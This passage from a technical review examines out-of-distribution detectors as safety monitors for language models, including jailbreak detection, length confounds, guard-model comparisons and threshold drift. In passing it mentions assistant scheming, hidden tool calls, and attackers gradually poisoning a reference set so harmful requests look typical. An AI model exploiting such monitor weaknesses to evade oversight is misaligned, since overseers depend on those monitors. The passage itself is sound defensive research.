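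Unequal tuning can also create a gain by leaving the baseline weak. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared four detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets. Their own detector, POD, scores an image by its average squared distance to a sample of training images from the nearest class. It had a better AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when ODIN used standard settings, but on only 8 when they tuned ODIN's settings with OOD samples. For four of their baselines, Lee and Kang set each method's constant on the test data itself, so that any unfairness favoured the older methods.

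### Do detector rankings carry over?

None of the detectors that Tajwar and colleagues compared was best on all 16 pairs, and changing the amount of training data could reverse a ranking. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training sets but on only 3 with a tenth of the data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate well. With the full training sets, Mahalanobis distance also beat the plain softmax score on 14 pairs. Coin flips would produce 14 or more wins about 0.2 per cent of the time, yet with less data it won on only 7. A significant result across datasets therefore holds only for the conditions that all the datasets shared, such as the use of full training sets.

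They also built two small artificial datasets to show that such reversals can occur without noise or careless experiments. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the class boundary. A distance score has an AUROC of 100 per cent, while softmax has 0 because the classifier is most confident about those points. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray ID points. Softmax has an AUROC of 100 per cent, but the stray points reduce the distance score's AUROC to 32.5 per cent.

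Later studies found the same instability with other models:

- *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. The versions had the same architecture and differed in how researchers had trained them, and no detector was best for all the training methods.
- *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that for models trained on images and text together, the best detector changes with the ID data and also when only the underlying model changes.
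- Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven algorithms for the related task of anomaly detection. The average ranks ran only from 3.37 to 4.88, so small changes in the benchmark could reorder them. The choice of settings and the number of datasets added much more uncertainty than the random seed or the metric.

Many papers run five seeds on a handful of datasets. Given the last result, using that computing time to run one or two seeds on more datasets would probably give better evidence about the ranking. These studies use images or general anomaly data, but the text results in earlier sections, such as those of Baran and colleagues, look no more stable.

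### When the same result has two values

Published figures can also change between versions of one paper. Hofmann and colleagues give different headline results for AP-OOD in their full paper and in the abstract listed by the conference.

| Mean FPR@95, per cent | Full paper | Conference abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, best earlier detector | 27.84 | 27.77 |
| Summarisation, AP-OOD | 4.67 | 5.91 |
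| Translation, best earlier detector | 77.08 | 75.19 |
| Translation, AP-OOD | 70.37 | 68.13 |

AP-OOD's improvement is similar in the abstract and the paper, at 22 to 23 points on summarisation and about 7 on translation. The absolute figures are less dependable, because they differ enough that a rival detector with a mean FPR@95 of 5.3 per cent on summarisation would beat AP-OOD's figure in the abstract but not the one in the paper.

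The full paper contains both summarisation figures for AP-OOD, since its additional experiments also give 5.91 per cent. Most of the difference comes from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the error is 12.9 per cent in the main results and 19.5 per cent in the additional ones. Each figure averages five runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.2 points. The gap is about five times its standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, and some detail of the set-up probably changed. Anyone who cites the result should name the version and take the baseline from the same one.

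### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims a gain across datasets should give readers enough to check it:

1. The FPR@95 of both detectors on every dataset, with the positive class stated, and the median and worst result beside the mean.
2. The mean with and without any excluded dataset, and the rule for excluding it.
3. Which OOD data the researchers used to choose settings, and whether any came from a test source.
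4. How many settings they tried for the new detector and for each baseline.
5. What a new seed changes: the training run, the data split or the held-out classes.
6. A paired test with one pair per dataset, stating whether it is one-sided and how many tests the paper ran.
7. The same test for whatever the method is supposed to leave unharmed, such as in-domain detection behind a domain filter.

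## Do text benchmarks test unfamiliarity or something simpler?

A detector can score better on every dataset by using a shortcut that all the datasets share. The most obvious shortcut in text is length. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews average 230, so a program that only counts tokens could tell most of them apart.

### A detector that only counts tokens

Suppose such a counter accepts the middle 95 per cent of ID lengths and flags anything shorter or longer. Chen and colleagues give only average lengths, so the spread here is an assumption: SST-2 lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 9 tokens, and IMDB lengths follow a log-normal one (their logarithms are normal) with a standard deviation of 170 tokens. With SST-2 as ID, the counter accepts reviews of up to about 37 tokens. Only 0.7 per cent of IMDB reviews are that short, and that share is its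 FPR@95. With IMDB as ID, it accepts reviews of 51 to 674 tokens, which excludes almost all of SST-2, so its FPR@95 is close to zero. Both rates are far lower than those of Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features.

The counter would be useless for detecting unseen classes, because the two sets have nearly the same average length. The table lists the lengths next to the results of nearest neighbours on pretrained RoBERTa features.

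| ID → OOD | Mean tokens, ID | Mean tokens, OOD | FPR@95, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | 19 | 230 | 0.0 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 230 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Toxic tweets → Wikipedia comments | 17 | 68 | 33.1 |
| Wikipedia comments → toxic tweets | 68 | 17 | 80.0 |
| News Category, unseen classes | 30 | 29 | 84.6 |
| AG News, unseen classes | 23 | 21 | 81.9 |
| CLINC150, unseen intents | 8 | 9 | 70.7 |
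| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 7 | 7 | 18.5 |

Pretrained features do best when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts differ twelvefold in average length, and mostly do badly when the lengths hardly differ. ROSTD is a clear exception, with a low error and no difference in average length. This pattern doesn't prove that the detector relies on length, because the pairs with different lengths also come from different sources. The benchmark can't separate sensitivity to style from sensitivity to length, because every pair with background shift differs in both.

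### Why attention scores follow length

The problem also affects white-box detectors, which use a model's internal values. Saghir (2026) argues in *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* that several of them mostly measure input length. These are the published methods CED and RAUQ, the confidence of the safety classifier WildGuard, and attention entropy, which Saghir added as a baseline. Each score's correlation with length was at least 0.61 in absolute value, and CED's was between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on the task. The paper was later revised as *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, which changes some of its conclusions.

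Attention is the step in which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. The token at position $t$ gives a weight $\alpha_i$ to itself and to each earlier token, and the weights sum to one. Their entropy measures how evenly the model spreads them:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i \;\leq\; \log t$$

The entropy reaches its maximum, $\log t$, when all $t$ weights are equal. Averaging this maximum over a text of $T$ tokens gives

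$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log t \approx \log T - 1$$

for long texts. The exact average is 2.1 for 19 tokens and 4.5 for 230, so the longer text can have more than twice the entropy whatever it is about.

This shows only that the maximum possible entropy rises with length. If a token always splits its attention equally between two others, its entropy is $\log 2$ in a text of any length. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show that the entropy depends on how many tokens have attention scores close to the highest one. If the model scales its scores up enough to separate these tokens, the entropy collapses even in a long context. The case against attention entropy therefore also depends on measurements. In Saghir's tests, its correlation with length was between 0.84 and 0.91.

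Dividing by $\log t$ corrects for length only when attention spreads evenly. For the token that always attends to two others, the corrected value is $\log 2 / \log t$, which now falls as the text gets longer. RAUQ includes a correction of this kind, but its correlation with length was still between 0.62 and 0.91.

### What survived when lengths matched

In four tasks, Saghir tested how well the scores separated ordinary text from toxic chat, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety training), hate speech and spam. The jailbreak prompts were about 3.2 times as long as the ordinary ones, and spam was about 2.5 times as long as ordinary messages. Token count alone had an AUROC of 87.4 per cent on jailbreaks and 91.9 per cent on spam, roughly as good as CED and RAUQ. Only the hate speech had the same average length as the ordinary text it was compared with.

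To remove the length difference, Saghir sorted the ID and OOD texts together into ten bins by token count, each with about the same number of texts. In each bin, Saghir randomly discarded texts from the larger class until both classes were the same size. For example, a bin with 30 ordinary messages and 4 spam messages would keep 4 of each. Saghir then computed AUROC on all the remaining texts together. On jailbreaks, matching reduced the ratio of average lengths from 3.27 to 1.03. The table gives AUROC after matching, with values from both versions of the paper where they differ.

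| AUROC, per cent | Toxic chat | Jailbreak | Hate speech | Spam | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 53.0 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Attention entropy | 50.9 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 52.7 |
| CED, first version | 50.9 | 51.9 | 50.3 | 43.2 | 49.1 |
| CED, revision | 52.0 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 82.8 | 63.7 |
| Trajectory distance, first version | 58.0 | 85.0 | 60.5 | 84.8 | 72.1 |
| Trajectory distance, revision | 42.0 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 84.8 | 62.8 |

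In the first version, all the older scores fall to near chance, but Saghir's own score, trajectory distance, does not. It uses the nine layer-to-layer features mentioned earlier. Saghir expected it to resist the confound because a hidden vector stays the same size however long the text is, while the number of attention weights grows.

The revision weakens both parts of this result. The two values for trajectory distance add up to 100 on each task, toxic chat and hate speech, because the first version had used the labels to decide whether a large or a small distance counted as unusual. A developer without labelled OOD texts can't do that. When large distances always count as unusual, the score ranks texts backwards on both tasks. Saghir had also used the same labelled examples to choose the nine features from 21 candidates. On new texts from the same sources, the mean fell further, to 57.5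 per cent.

CED changed for a different reason. The first version describes it as an attention-based method, but the revision follows CED's released code, which compares a text's embedding with those of reference texts. In that form it reaches 82.8 per cent on spam with lengths matched, and its mean is slightly above that of trajectory distance. So the evidence that matching lengths removes the signal is good for RAUQ and attention entropy, at least in the 600-million-parameter model Saghir used, but not for CED.

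Averaged embeddings can also reflect a text's length. If token vectors vary independently, the random variation in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the average for a 19-token text varies about 3.5 times as much as for a 230-token text. In the first version, nearest neighbours on the vectors that enter the first layer had an AUROC of 75.9 per cent on jailbreaks before length matching and 38.9 per cent after. On the last layer, matching lowered the AUROC only from 74.5 to 68.4 per cent. On spam, matching raised the last-layer AUROC from 86.1 to 93.9 per cent, so a difference in length can also hide a real signal.

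### Two pathways, or one dataset?

From these results Saghir proposed that a language model provides two kinds of evidence. Embeddings represent what a text is about, so they should detect new topics and distinctive vocabulary. The processing trajectory, the way vectors change across layers, represents how the model handles the text, so it should detect inputs with ordinary words but an unusual purpose, such as a jailbreak disguised as a story. In the first version, nearest neighbours on the last layer did better on spam, toxic chat and news topics, while trajectory distance did better on hate speech and two sets of jailbreak prompts.

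The evidence so far supports the embedding half of the proposal. With word counts matched, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than trajectory distance on all six datasets of unseen topics or intents. Their AUROC ranged from 92.1 per cent on ROSTD, against 64.0 for trajectory distance, to 57.3 on Banking77, against 52.9.

Little evidence now supports the processing half of the claim. Once Saghir fixed the direction of the scores, nearest neighbours led on hate speech and both methods fell below chance on toxic chat, which left only the two jailbreak sets as possible support. The first version describes the second set as coming from a separate source, but according to the revision, both sets came from the same collection and shared hundreds of examples. On new prompts from that collection, trajectory distance led by 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −14.9 to 29.5. The interval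 is wide because only 18 prompts per class remained after matching.

Saghir also intervened on the model's internal activations and found that attention mattered more for jailbreaks, while the layers that process each token separately mattered more for hate speech. This suggests the model handles the two kinds of text differently, but it doesn't show that a detector can use the difference on a new source.

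### Shortcuts that matching leaves in place

The benign and jailbreak prompts in the jailbreak collection come from different sources, so a detector might separate them by each source's typical wording or layout, even when lengths are matched. Results on other collections are consistent with this. With the same nine features and matched lengths, the AUROC was 85.0 per cent on the original collection, 62.3 per cent on JailbreakBench and 50.0 per cent on JailbreakHub. The other two sets may also contain harder prompts, so the drop doesn't prove that the detector relies on source, but it makes the original figure a poor guide to how well the score detects jailbreaks in general.

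Mislabelled examples push the error in the other direction. Suppose a share $m$ of the OOD test set is really in-distribution. The detector accepts about 95 per cent of those texts, as it should, and the evaluator counts each one as a mistake. If its true error on the rest is $F$, then

$$\text{measured FPR@95} = 0.95\,m + (1 - m)F$$

With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, a perfect detector would have an FPR@95 of 9.5 per cent.

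Some classes in News Category, a set of labelled news articles, overlap in meaning. Saghir took the five most frequent classes as ID, including "Wellness" and "Style & Beauty", and everything else as OOD. The OOD classes therefore include "Healthy Living" and "Style", so a detector that accepts an article on healthy living is marked wrong for a reasonable decision. Uppaal and colleagues avoided this by keeping classes with similar meanings on the same side of the split. Detectors using pretrained features still had an FPR@95 of at least 84.5 per cent, so overlapping labels can't be the main reason they miss unseen classes.

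### When every detector scores zero

Some pairs of ID and OOD datasets are so easy that different detectors get the same score on them. Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as ID and texts from seven other datasets as OOD. On six of the seven, nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance both had an FPR@95 of 0.0 per cent with pretrained features. But on the unseen classes of News Category, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 81.6 per cent and Mahalanobis distance had one of 55.0 per cent.

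Design choices can look unimportant for the same reason. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference on these pairs between using the start token's vector and averaging all the token vectors, but Chen and colleagues found large differences between pooling methods on harder pairs.

Differences in length probably help make the easy pairs easy. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, while Chen and colleagues give averages between 10 and 48 for the five shorter datasets they paired with the posts. The seventh dataset in Uppaal and colleagues' tests was IMDB, whose average of 230 is close to that of the posts. They also cut texts off at 256 tokens, which would narrow the gap further. The IMDB pair was the only one of the seven with an error above zero, but that error was only 1.2 per cent with Mahalanobis distance. This is good evidence that pretrained features can recognise a large change of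 subject and genre without much help from length.

### When length is a fair signal

Length can be a valid reason to flag a text. A 230-token review is out-of-distribution for SST-2 because the process behind that dataset would almost never produce one. Chen and colleagues would reject such texts where mistakes have serious consequences. If the aim is to catch any departure from the training source, a detector that flags texts for their length or style is working correctly.

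This defence holds only if text lengths in deployment differ as they do in the benchmark. A service trained on short reviews might receive unfamiliar texts that are just as short, and a detector that relied on length would miss them. The defence also fails when the detector is claimed to recognise content or intent. A jailbreak detector that relies on length would miss a short jailbreak and flag a long, harmless document.

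Even where length is a fair signal, its false alarms can fall mainly on people with complicated problems. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's valid requests are long because they describe such problems. A token counter could reject all of them and no other valid requests, and still meet the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms. And if length explains most of a detector's performance, an operator could replace the large model with a token counter, which costs almost nothing to run. Evaluations should therefore measure how much a detector improves on a token counter.

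### Controls that separate the explanations

The easiest control is to run the token counter on every pair and report its result beside the detector's. The counter should flag unusually short texts as well as long ones, as in the SST-2 example, and set its threshold on the same ID texts. Similar baselines could count punctuation marks or line breaks to check for differences in layout.

Matching lengths is a stronger test, but it works only when the two sets of texts overlap in length. Very few IMDB reviews are as short as a typical SST-2 review, so matching that pair would discard nearly everything. Even on spam, Saghir kept only 30 per cent of the texts, 59 per class. With so few texts, the 95 per cent threshold would depend on the three highest-scoring ordinary messages, so AUROC is a safer metric. The result also applies only to lengths found in both classes, and long spam may be easier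 or harder to detect than short spam.

Once the ID and OOD texts are matched on length, the token counter should have an AUROC near 50 per cent. Saghir checked this on Civil Comments, a large set of online comments, and got 49.8 per cent on the validation data and 50.1 on the test data. A result further from 50 would mean the bins were too wide. Shuffling the ID and OOD labels within each bin gives a significance test that also controls for length, because it breaks the labels' link with content but keeps their link with length.

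Truncation can test whether a score depends on length without any OOD texts. Saghir cut the same texts to lengths between 32 and 512 tokens and measured how some of the candidate features changed. Two features that compare the contributions of attention and the other layers had correlations with length of 0.63 and 0.71, although their values always lie within a fixed range. Shortening a text also removes content, so a change in the score isn't necessarily a fault, but a score that rises or falls steadily with every cut is suspect.

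Holding out classes from the same source as the out-of-distribution set controls for length, layout and origin together, provided that similar classes stay on the same side of the split. It can't test detection of background shift, because both sets share a source. Testing that would require pairs of datasets with the same labels and similar lengths but different sources, and none of the four background pairs in Chen and colleagues' benchmark meets all three conditions.

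## Can these detectors protect a deployed language model?

Most safety filters for language models are guard models, classifiers trained on examples of safe and harmful text. They can miss kinds of harm that those examples don't cover. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues propose modelling acceptable use instead and flagging whatever departs from it. Safe prompts serve as the ID data, so the developer needs no harmful examples. The proposal assumes that jailbreak prompts must depart from natural language and are therefore atypical.

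### How T3 measures typicality

Their detector, T3, compares each new prompt with a reference set of about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. Three sentence encoders each turn a prompt into a vector of length one. Around every reference vector, T3 draws a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It then calculates four numbers per encoder for the new prompt:

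- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one of the balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the prompt, divided by a constant.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball, which reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

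A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ID data, turns the resulting twelve numbers into an OOD score. A second version uses a mixture of Gaussians instead.

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. If half the batch consists of similar hateful messages, each one's nearest neighbours are also hateful, so its ball is small and contains few or no safe reference prompts. But a live service might receive one hateful message among 99 ordinary requests. Its ball must then be large enough to include $k$ ordinary requests, and on average it includes the same proportion of the reference prompts, since they come from the same distribution as the ordinary requests. The same is true of an ordinary request's ball, so recall and coverage can't help detect a lone harmful prompt.

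Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without these two numbers. FPR@95 was 21 to 35 per cent on four test sets, compared with 0.1 to 1.6 per cent for the full method. The higher figures are probably a better guide for a service where attacks are rare.

### T3 against guard models

The paper defines FPR@95 with harmful prompts as the positive class, but its figures fit the ID-positive convention, in which safe (in-distribution) prompts are the positive class. One test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones gave an FPR@95 of 4.35 per cent, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones. The figures below are therefore most likely the share of harmful prompts that the detectors missed.

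| FPR@95, per cent | T3 | Best guard model or moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | **2.0** | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
| Davidson, hateful tweets | **3.5** | 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2 | **14.1** (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | **17.3** | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | **45.4** | 66.9 (Llama Guard 3) |
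| HarmBench | 58.5 | **36.0** (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 87.6 | **72.7** (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest, plainly worded harmful questions | 87.6 | **73.8** (Perspective API) |

(T3 is the version with the support vector machine. Bold marks the lower value.)

T3 did best on abusive tweets but missed most of the harmful questions in BeaverTails and XSTest. The safe prompts in these tests are instructions to an assistant, so a detector could separate them from tweets without recognising anything offensive. A fairer test would add harmless tweets to the safe set. T3's error of about 1 per cent on requests that break policies on code has the same problem, because the safe set consists of general instructions.

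FPR@95 can also be unfair to guard models that output only "safe" or "unsafe". If such a model flags more than 5 per cent of the safe prompts, the only threshold that accepts 95 per cent of them accepts every prompt, so its FPR@95 is 100 per cent. Llama Guard 3's FPR@95 was 100 per cent on all six toxicity datasets when scored by its answers alone, but between 49 and 83 per cent when scored by the probability it gave to each answer.

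T3's results also depend on the encoders. With a larger, 4-billion-parameter embedding model, its error on OffensEval rose from 2.0 to 41.1 per cent. That was still far below the error of the older OOD detectors, but the increase weakens the paper's claim that the method, rather than the choice of embedding, explains the results.

#### Languages and running cost

Ganguly and colleagues say the T3 model in their multilingual tests was trained only on English text. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC stayed between 97.7 and 98.2 per cent. The AUROC of DuoGuard, a small guard model, ranged from 82.5 per cent in Russian to 99.3 per cent in French, and beat T3's in five languages, including English. T3 is more consistent across languages at ranking toxic prompts above the safe set. But anyone running a Hindi service also needs to know how often T3 flags harmless Hindi, which these tests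 don't measure.

T3 adds little running time. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and had it check unfinished answers every 20 tokens. This added 1.5 per cent to the running time for 500 prompts and 6 per cent for 5,000. However, the model that wrote the answers had only 125 million parameters, fewer than the encoders that checked it, and the test did not measure how accurately T3 judges unfinished answers.

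### PROOD scores the prompt and the response together

A question about how to kill a child could be about violence or about a stuck computer process, and the model's answer usually shows which. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, therefore scores both texts. The developer names a category such as "harmful or illegal", and the method has four steps:

1. Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't. Each must include a randomly chosen common word, which adds variety.
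2. The target model answers each prompt, and an encoder turns the prompt and the answer into one joined vector.
3. PROOD fits one Gaussian to the vectors that fit the category and another to the rest.
4. For a new prompt and response $Z$, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio $\Lambda(Z) = \log \frac{p_+(Z)}{p_-(Z)}$.

Each Gaussian keeps only the variance of every coordinate and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response. A full covariance matrix would have over 8 million entries, far too many to estimate from 200 examples, and a version that used one had an F1 score of zero.

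PROOD recalculates the ratio after each token of the response. It stops the response if the probability of the category exceeds 99 per cent, and accepts it if the probability falls below 1 per cent or if 20 tokens pass without a decision. An accepted response continues, so little computation is wasted.

On AdvBench, FPR@95 was 2.1 per cent for PROOD and 7.8 per cent for COOD, an earlier detector that uses only the prompt. On requests that need a missing tool, such as a question about today's weather, the figures were 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. On OR-Bench, which mixes toxic prompts with harmless ones on sensitive topics, PROOD had an F1 of 0.927 and GPT-4 had 0.911.

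The FPR@95 figures need caution because some baseline results are impossible. Tint reports an FPR@95 of 7.8 per cent and an AUROC of 82.1 per cent for COOD in the same test. But with that FPR@95, the area under the ROC curve must be at least $0.95 \times 0.922 = 0.876$, or 87.6 per cent. Two results for another baseline have the same problem.

PROOD also lacks T3's main attraction. It needs a named category for each kind of harm, as Tint acknowledges, so it is closer to a guard model trained on synthetic examples than to a detector of anything unfamiliar.

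### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to using OOD detection for safety is that many harmless requests are unusual and many harmful ones are worded like ordinary requests. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this objection in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model on a restricted set of chats, so they knew which failures were new to it. They then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score and set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary safe chats.

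| Share of chats flagged, per cent | Guard model | Guard model with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Scheming by the assistant | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Tool calls hidden from the user | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| *Mean of seven harmful sets* | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Harmless chats in Swahili | 0.0 | 98.4 |

The distance improved detection on all seven harmful sets, and adding perplexity raised the mean to 45.7 per cent. In one model family, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters with OOD detection did at least as well as one of 32 billion without it. But the combined system flagged nearly every harmless Swahili chat and almost none of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues calculated the distance from the guard model's own vectors, and they suggest that training had removed distinctions the model didn't need, much like the effect of fine-tuning described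 earlier.

They answer the objection by saying that developers can add harmless anomalies to the training data. When they added 20 Swahili chats to the data used to calculate the distance, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent and the mean detection rate stayed at 44.8 per cent. The fix is easy, but someone has to notice the problem first, and 7.6 per cent is still well above the 1 per cent target.

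In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in detectors fitted only to safe text. They took sparse features from six language models, grouped the safe examples into clusters and scored each new text by its distance from the nearest cluster. On text from two harmless sources absent from the training data, the false alarm rate ranged from 12 to 92 per cent, depending on the model.

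Their remedy is to rescale the scores separately in each cluster, using labelled samples of 1 per cent of the unsafe texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones. This cut the false alarm rate to at most 4.1 per cent. It works because the two groups mostly land in different clusters, so lowering the scores in one set of clusters has little effect on the other. The labelled sample can still be large, though. With Llama 3, one cluster alone held over 60,000 unsafe texts, and 1 per cent of those is about 600. The test also used the same two harmless sources as the rescaling, so a third source might cause false alarms again.

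Ganguly and colleagues reply that T3 works when the reference set represents safe use well, and that guard models also fail when their training data don't match the traffic. They report that T3 failed completely in one test, which used preferred chatbot answers as ID and rejected answers as OOD. Every method had an AUROC near 50 per cent, because the "safe" answers also contained plenty of profanity. For borderline cases, they recommend combining T3 with a method that reasons about intent.

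In another test, T3 missed only 2 of 46 harmful requests disguised as study questions. This is encouraging but limited evidence about deliberate evasion, because the safe prompts were general instructions. A test with real students' questions would show whether T3 can distinguish them from the disguised requests.

The paper reports that T3 cut over-refusal on OR-Bench by 75 per cent, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. For this test, the researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so it had already learned to accept such prompts. The best reported error, 22.2 per cent, is also what 133 missed prompts out of 600 toxic ones would give. Neither figure shows how often T3 would refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics if it were fitted to general instructions.

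### Choosing an alarm rate

The safety classifiers described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuse 0.05 per cent of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate built into FPR@95, a detector would wrongly flag about 50,000. Anthropic's classifiers learn from labelled examples, so their success isn't evidence for OOD detection, but their refusal rate shows how few requests a large service may aim to refuse. The published results for T3 and PROOD don't include a detection rate at such a strict threshold. Setting the threshold would also be hard, because with 10,000 safe requests it would depend on the five highest scores.

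An operator should also check who receives the false alarms. Chen, Kur and colleagues set one threshold for Llama 3 that flagged 5 per cent of safe texts overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, 71 had no false alarms, but in seven the detector flagged more than half the safe texts. If the clusters correspond to topics, some users would hardly be able to use the service.

### What should follow a flag?

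How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. It can refuse the request, send it to another model, or pass the conversation to a person. Tint points out that different kinds of flag deserve different treatment. Junk text might need only an error message, while a suspected attack might need a security review. Some commercial products block the request. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, for example, lets an operator list a few permitted phrases, such as "write code", and block any prompt that isn't similar enough to them.

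Anthropic screens all traffic with a lightweight probe of the model's internal activations and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier for a second check. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. This design can tolerate more false alarms at the first stage. If the probe flagged 5 per cent of harmless exchanges and the classifier upheld 1 per cent of those flags, the system would refuse 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges.

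An OOD detector would be a risky first stage in such a system, because the second stage never receives what the first one misses. T3 missed 58.5 per cent of HarmBench prompts with a 5 per cent alarm rate. It makes more sense to run the guard model on everything and use the OOD score as additional evidence, as Feng and colleagues do. Chen, Kur and colleagues likewise advise against using detectors like theirs alone. They warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more harmful text through.

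### When the traffic drifts

A threshold that is right at launch can become wrong as users change. The gate by Li and colleagues for filtering requests to a service comes with a guarantee. If the operator sets the threshold on $M$ valid requests to reject a share $\varepsilon$ of them, the probability of rejecting a future valid request is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

With 999 requests and a 5 per cent budget, the limit is 5.1 per cent. But the guarantee holds only if future valid requests come from the same distribution as those 999. A new product or a new group of users could break it without anyone noticing.

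Li and colleagues also describe a running test of whether the gate rejects more than its budget. They use it to check separate streams of requests, but an operator could apply it to live traffic. Suppose the budget is 5 per cent and the operator wants to detect a rise to 20 per cent. The test tracks an evidence score that starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies the score by $0.20/0.05 = 4$, and each acceptance multiplies it by $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$. If the true rejection rate stays within 5 per cent, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however often the operator looks. At a rejection rate of 20 per cent, it typically reaches 100 after about 33 requests.

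The evidence shrinks during normal traffic, so later changes are harder to detect. After 1,000 ordinary requests, the evidence would need about 700 requests at the higher rate to reach 100. The operator should therefore restart the test regularly, although each restart adds another small chance of a false alarm.

The test can't distinguish a rise in unsupported requests from a change in how valid users write. Someone has to read a sample of the rejected requests to find out. If they are valid, the operator can add them to the reference data and set the threshold again. Adding flagged requests automatically would be unsafe, because anyone who sent enough of them could gradually make harmful requests look typical.
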